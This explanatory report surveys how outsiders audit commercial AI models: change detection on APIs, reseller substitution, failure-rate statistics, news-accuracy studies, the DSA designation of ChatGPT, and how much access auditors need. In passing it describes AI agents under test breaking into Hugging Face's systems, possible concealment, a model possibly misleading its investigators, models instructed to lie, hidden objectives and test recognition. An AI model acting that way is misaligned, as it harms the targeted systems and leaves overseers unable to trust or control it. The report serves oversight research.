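The true number of altered endpoints may have been higher. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration only 77% of the time, and an endpoint passed if it matched Meta's weights at either of two common levels of precision. An altered model is not necessarily worse, though. On a programming task, larger distances between outputs were only loosely associated with larger differences in accuracy.

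Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and says the team shared nothing with the companies before publication. The team also released its code and data, so others can check the result.

Nobody outside OpenAI has a trusted copy of GPT-4 to compare the service against. With a closed model like this one, an auditor can only compare today's answers with answers saved earlier. This shows whether the service has changed, but not whether it was ever the model the company advertised.

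### Checking every hour

A single test goes out of date as soon as the company changes the chatbot, and frequent testing used to be expensive. DailyBench, a volunteer project, ran a set of standard questions on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability before choosing one, and some APIs return the highest of these probabilities. The researchers sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities. These fluctuate a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared the averages for each 24 hours with those for the next 24. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, checking a model this way every hour for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for Model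 Equality Testing.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers counted only large and sudden shifts, so they may have missed gradual ones. When they asked four companies about some of the changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

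The team found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The ChatGPT app may still have changed, because OpenAI can alter the app's instructions, filters or choice of model without changing the endpoints.

Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by a partly different team, describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability. With randomness set to its minimum, a model gives the same first token every time to most prompts, but to these it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that it gives only one of the two tokens.

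The researchers used five such prompts and asked each one three times. If the model has not changed and the two possible tokens are equally likely, the three replies to a prompt will all agree by chance a quarter of the time. All five sets of replies will agree in about one check in a thousand (0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001), so fifteen very short replies are enough for a useful alarm.

Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a model from the French developer Mistral to an entirely different model. The method fails when a model's reasoning is hidden and the auditor cannot see its first token. It also requires a new search for undecided prompts on each model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids that search by using one fixed set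 of prompts for every model.

An auditor can use any of these alarms to decide when to look more closely, but not to learn what changed or whether it matters. A company could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model. There is no evidence that any company has done so. But in September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when they are used through OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests impossible there.

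Companies can also miss changes in their own systems. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers for weeks before anyone identified the cause. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### When researchers test the wrong model

Such changes can also undermine published research. OpenAI and other developers do not sell access in some countries, including China, and many researchers there use resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services, which they call shadow APIs, in the code behind 187 academic papers.

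Researchers examined 24 endpoints at three of the services that resell access to AI models. Eleven failed a test that identifies a model from its style of answering, and three more gave answers unusually far from the official model's. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the resellers. The resellers' scores for harmful answers ranged from below the official model's to nearly twice as high.

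So a paper that reports a dangerous flaw in Gemini, or finds it safe, may describe some other model. Identifying a model by its style gives only a probable answer and does not prove that a reseller swapped the model on purpose. The three services were among the most popular, so the results may not hold for the other 14. Still, an auditor who reports on a named model should say how they accessed it.

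### What 3,000 good answers can prove

Even an auditor who is certain which model they are testing will struggle to measure rare failures. Suppose they send a chatbot 3,000 prompts and get no dangerous answers. If the chatbot really fails with probability p, the chance of 3,000 good answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The usual upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

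If an auditor sends a chatbot about 3,000 prompts and sees no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts. If people have 100 million conversations with the chatbot each day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 failures a day. The true number might be 50 or zero, but this test cannot distinguish those from 100,000.

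To lower the limit to 100 failures a day, the auditor would need three million prompts without a failure. No team could read that many answers, so software would have to grade them, and its mistakes could easily outnumber the real failures. The chatbot might also change before the test ended.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what people ask, but outsiders cannot obtain such a sample. It also treats one prompt as one conversation, although some harms may develop only over hundreds of messages.

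An auditor can do much better by concentrating on risky subjects. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about self-harm, or 100,000 a day. If the auditor sends 3,000 realistic prompts on that subject and finds no failures, the 0.1% limit on the failure rate applies to those 100,000 conversations, or at most about 100 failures a day. But the auditor needs to know how common such conversations are and what people say in them, and the company holds that information.

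### Asking chatbots about the news

Common failures are much easier to measure. In one of the largest outside audits of chatbots, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries tested how the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

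In late May and early June 2025, the broadcasters asked each chatbot the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from audiences and included "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Journalists judged 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting.

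At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracies at 20% and missing context at 14%. The share of answers with problems varied widely between chatbots.

| Chatbot | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
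| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raises the overall figure considerably, from about 34% for the other three chatbots together to 45%. A missing or wrong link could also count as a significant problem, so the 20% for accuracy is a better guide than the 45% to how often the chatbots misinformed people.

The wording of the questions may have added to the sourcing problems. Each broadcaster told the chatbots to use that broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on one of the station's satirical programmes, presented it as fact, and linked to a British newspaper's video instead of the programme. These were Gemini's errors, but it might not have used that programme without the instruction to use Radio France's material.

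The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Their journalists are well qualified to spot errors about their own reporting, but a panel with no stake would have been more convincing.

The BBC published an earlier, smaller study in February 2025, which allows a comparison over time. The share of the BBC's chatbot answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the second round. Each broadcaster had only 120 answers in that round, from 30 questions put to four chatbots, so the 37% could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction. The BBC also switched to the chatbots' free versions for the second round. The chatbots probably improved, but it is hard to say by how much. They also declined fewer questions, 0.5% compared with 3% in the first round.

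The EBU (2025) called for continuous independent monitoring and said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. No repeat of the full study had appeared by early December 2026, and the study's figures describe products that the companies have since replaced. The British think tank IPPR ran a smaller test of four AI tools with 100 news queries. Its press release, *Revealed*, reports that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. IPPR looked at which outlets the tools linked to, while the EBU's journalists also judged whether the answers were right.

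### Evidence from real conversations

Some evidence comes from real use. People can export their chat histories and donate them to researchers, as TikTok users have done with their viewing histories. Donated chats show what people ask and how a long conversation develops. But someone who has confided in a chatbot about an illness or a crime is unlikely to hand over that conversation, so donations will tend to leave out the subjects where a bad answer does the most damage. Researchers also use LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of about a million conversations from a website where people tried out different models. People trying out a model may not ask what they would ask in private.

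Incident reports from users, journalists and companies reveal failures that no auditor thought to test for, such as Grok's altered instructions. But they cannot show how common a failure is, because a hundred reports could come from a thousand conversations or a billion. They also leave out harms that nobody notices or wants to talk about.

Developers have the full conversation logs, so they could calculate the figure missing from the self-harm example, the share of conversations on that subject. But the developer decides what counts as self-harm and which results to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the count. Mistakes can also go unnoticed. Researchers had used Facebook's incomplete data on shared links for two years before one of them found that it did not match a report the company had published.

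### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first generative AI service subject to the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. Search Engine Journal notes that the designation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but OpenAI could face fines of up to 6% of its global revenue if it breaks the rules.

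OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for an independent audit every year, and give eligible researchers access to data. It will also have to keep a public archive of advertisements, having announced a few weeks earlier that ChatGPT users across Europe would see them. Regulators will be able to demand internal data to check that OpenAI complies, according to *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

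It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web. But many conversations involve no search, including most of those in which people might confide in it. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. They also see an argument for including ordinary chat, because the DSA requires a company to assess its service's "related systems", and the same model writes answers with and without search. If the Commission rejects that argument, OpenAI might have to assess how ChatGPT answers a question about an election when it searches the web, but not when it answers without searching.

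The new duties clearly cover news answers that involve a search. The DSA lists harm to media pluralism among the systemic risks, so Vermeulen and Lemoine expect that OpenAI will have to assess how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources. The EBU study's questions and criteria could be used to check that assessment.

The right to public data will help researchers less with chatbots than with social media, because chatbots have few public posts to collect. Researchers will mostly need to apply for internal data, which is slower. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already doing this to investigate Google's AI summaries. But Bruns reported that regulators had approved no such applications by mid-September, so AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not yet received data.

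Two kinds of record would be especially useful to request: a dated list of changes to ChatGPT's models, instructions and filters, and counts of conversations by subject. The list would let researchers match each test result to the version that produced it. The yearly auditors will need it too, as KPMG needed one at TikTok. The counts would show auditors where to concentrate their prompts, and OpenAI could supply them without handing over anyone's messages.

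## How much access an auditor of an AI model needs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They saw internal records that nobody could get by questioning a chatbot, but they had to agree on conditions with OpenAI.

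For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices and looked into seven questions, including what instructions the agents had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Six of the questions resembled ones the investigators had proposed in an earlier article. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of its test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreed scope did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether there had been similar incidents, or how training had produced the behaviour.

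Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators fairly generous access. It supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and the messages the agents had exchanged. The investigators also talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model to analyse the records. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. They also could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to request each dataset.

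OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. For example, it removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators wrote that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The original plan allowed only two days. OpenAI selected the roughly 285 transcripts that the investigators worked with at first, and on their third visit it supplied 1,196 that matched a simple search. To check for gaps, the investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good check, but the messages also came from OpenAI, so it mainly shows that two sets of the company's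 records agree.

Nobody could read that much material in six days, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. That model had taken part in the break-in. The investigators caught errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. But the outside investigators did not see the report before publication or check its claims. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that the incident did not trigger the reporting duty in California's AI safety law, which defines critical incidents narrowly.

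### What questioning a model cannot reveal

Most outside auditors of commercial AI models have had much less to work with. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, wrote that audits of the leading models had mostly relied on black-box access. They argued that this is too little, for several reasons:

- A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and will miss unusual failures.
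- Auditors cannot test the model separately from the filters around it.
- A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.
- When a language model explains its own decision, the explanation often does not match how it reached the decision.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use the results to search directly for failures. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which may bring back harmful abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove.

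Another method is to look for information inside the model. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the answers it gives to users who say they are liberal with those it gives to users who say they are conservative. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's internal activations. Casper and colleagues argue that if the classifier fails, this is stronger evidence than black-box tests can provide that the model does not pander. The strength of this evidence depends on the classifier, because a better one might find what the first one missed.

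"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also says auditors should have "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Audits of widely used training datasets, for instance, have found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box results come from the system itself and reflect how it would behave in practice, and the same test works on models with very different internals. This is compatible with Casper's position that black-box access is not enough, since the paper defends it only as a minimum. Inspecting a model's weights also doesn't replace testing the finished app, which has added instructions and filters.

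### Why developers refuse more

Developers worry that giving auditors access could compromise trade secrets, security and privacy. An auditor might take a training method to a competitor. Stolen weights would let someone run a powerful model without the developer's safeguards. Training data and users' conversations may contain personal information about people who never agreed to an audit.

Casper and colleagues answer the first two worries with methods from other fields. A company could run an auditor's analysis on its own servers and return only the results, so the weights would stay on those servers. The auditor could first develop the analysis on a mock model. Certain combinations of weights and activations in the results may still let someone reconstruct the weights, so the researchers suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

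Alternatively, auditors could work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Like financial auditors, they would be bound by confidentiality contracts. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since AI companies constantly recruit from one another.

These are good answers, but nuclear inspectors and financial auditors are backed by treaties and laws. Casper and colleagues accept that contracts alone may not bind auditors as firmly as employees are bound. Working on site also does little for privacy, since the auditor still reads whatever the records contain. But companies already accept some risk when they sell black-box access. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used it to extract training data and to train rival models on the model's answers.

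### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an audit improves with greater access, and whether more data or computing power can make up for a lack of access. Cen also co-wrote the paper that defends black-box access as a minimum.

The researchers simulated each auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to do the audit from examples with known answers. They varied the auditor's access, data and compute. Access was how much of the audited model's calculation the probe could see. At the lowest level, it saw only the model's answer. The next level added a measure of the model's confidence. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps of its calculation, one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data was the number of queries or answers the auditor had. Compute was the size of the probe, measured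 by its number of parameters, which are the values it adjusts as it learns.

The researchers trained 64 probes for each combination of resources, then drew contour lines connecting combinations that worked equally well. If a line connects a combination with a lot of access and little data to one with little access and a lot of data, the auditor can use more of one resource to make up for having less of the other.

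| | Fairness | Dishonest answers to the auditor | Lies by language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
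| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

### The fairness audit

The probe had to estimate the demographic parity gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is 1 if the classifier accepts person x and 0 if it rejects them, A is the person's group, and E means the average. If a classifier accepts 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. New York's impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one, giving 0.75.

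More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest probes. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The gap between the two groups' acceptance rates is a fact about the classifier's outputs, and the main difficulty in measuring it is sampling enough of them. Seeing the hidden layers does not enlarge the sample. Suppose an auditor without a probe compares the two acceptance rates, both near 50%. With 50 queries per group, the standard error is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, so the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points. With 5,000 queries per group, the standard error falls to 0.01.

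The benefit of compute is harder to interpret because some of the improvement from larger probes came from replacing ones that barely worked. With 100 queries, the probe took 5,450 numbers as input, so even one with a single neuron per layer exceeded the two smallest parameter budgets.

### Detecting dishonest answers

A developer could give an auditor an answer that the model did not produce for that query. Goyal and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect this. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

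In this test, the probe scored about 0.5 when it had access only to the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, no matter how much data or compute it used. Adding the confidence measure raised the score by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped once the probe had access to more than the predictions, but only up to about 100 per model.

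The average score with full access was only about 0.69, though this includes probes trained on a single query per model. The auditor also has to trust that the internal data are genuine. Goyal and colleagues argue that many layers of activations are harder to fake than one answer, but an auditor who can run the model is better protected against faked data. An outsider who queries a public service also has some protection, if the company does not know which customer is the auditor.

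### When data can replace access

The third audit used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, four language models whose weights anyone can download. In each transcript, a user asked whether a statement was true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model, when instructed to deceive, gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

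The table gives average scores for the largest probes. "Without hidden layers" means the probe received the reply and a summary of the probabilities the model gave to the words in that reply.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers | 100 transcripts with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |
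| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 |

On Mistral, an auditor could make up for having no access to hidden layers by using roughly ten times as much data. About 1,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave a score of 0.856, slightly better than 100 transcripts with one layer. On Gemma, the two options were practically equal. On Qwen, an auditor without hidden layers did far worse even with 30 times as much data. Regulators therefore could not use these results to set a single figure, for all models, for how much extra data makes up for missing access, even for one kind of audit.

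Combining access to hidden layers with transcripts gave the best results. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, the average score was 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a small part of full white-box access provided most of the benefit. Auditors and developers may therefore have some room to negotiate how much access an audit needs.

But when Goyal and colleagues tried the probes on other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge of something the model knew, the average score with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data often made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, apparently because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. The probes may partly have detected traces of the instruction to deceive, in which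 case access to hidden layers helps less than it appears to in the table.

### What the simulations leave out

Goyal and colleagues could train and score their probes because they knew which answers were dishonest and how large each fairness gap was, which is what a real auditor is trying to find out. The small classifiers had only five inputs, and the researchers invented the data. Their framework is a way for researchers to learn what auditors need, and they do not present it as a method for real audits.

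Lies also made up roughly half of the replies in the transcripts. Suppose instead that one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 95% of lies but wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. Among 100,000 replies, it would catch 95 lies and flag 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. An auditor would still have to investigate thousands of replies by other means.

The results also apply only to the probes tested, and a better method might need less access or make better use of it. The experiment did not go beyond access to hidden layers, so it did not test fine-tuning, training data, internal documents or logs, which are a large part of Casper's case. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing exercise that provides some evidence on these. A team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did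 not.

The simulations are good evidence against demanding the same access for every audit, but they do not show how much access would be enough to judge whether a company's newest model is safe.

### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model is too late, because the company may already have used it internally for months. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model cannot show. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo's business is evaluating models, and three of its staff were among the 21 authors of Casper's paper, so it has an interest in wider access. Still, the Hugging Face incident began during a test inside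 OpenAI and mainly involved a model the company did not intend to release.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators (outside teams that work within a company) "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. More than 100 people then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose what access they had, do no other significant business with AI companies, and take no payment that depends on their findings.

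Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets. The safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The bar on working at two companies is a reasonable way to prevent leaks, but having employees watch could discourage staff from speaking freely. Redaction is the hardest problem, because the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones that show how risky a model is.

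On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training records and the computing power to run its own tests. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

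These terms are better than those of the Hugging Face investigation, mainly because the evaluators have months instead of days. Mowshowitz welcomes them but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI still chooses which resources each team gets. He also thinks Goodfire's work, intended mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, looks more like contracting than independent evaluation.

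Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Even unpaid evaluators, as METR's were at OpenAI, may hold back if they want to be invited again. Giving government bodies access is also voluntary. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

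Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A company's training may only have taught its models to do well on the existing tests. Goyal's probes support her point, since they did poorly on unfamiliar lies despite having plenty of access.

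Independent outsiders cannot see training records or unreleased models, but the company cannot edit their reports, and many teams can repeat the same test. Goyal's results suggest that outsiders with enough queries can do nearly as well as insiders on questions about outputs, such as whether a hiring model treats two groups differently. Embedded evaluators would add more by examining what happened in training and whether the company's monitoring works. They could also confirm which version of a model the public is using and save a copy, so outsiders would know exactly which version they had tested.
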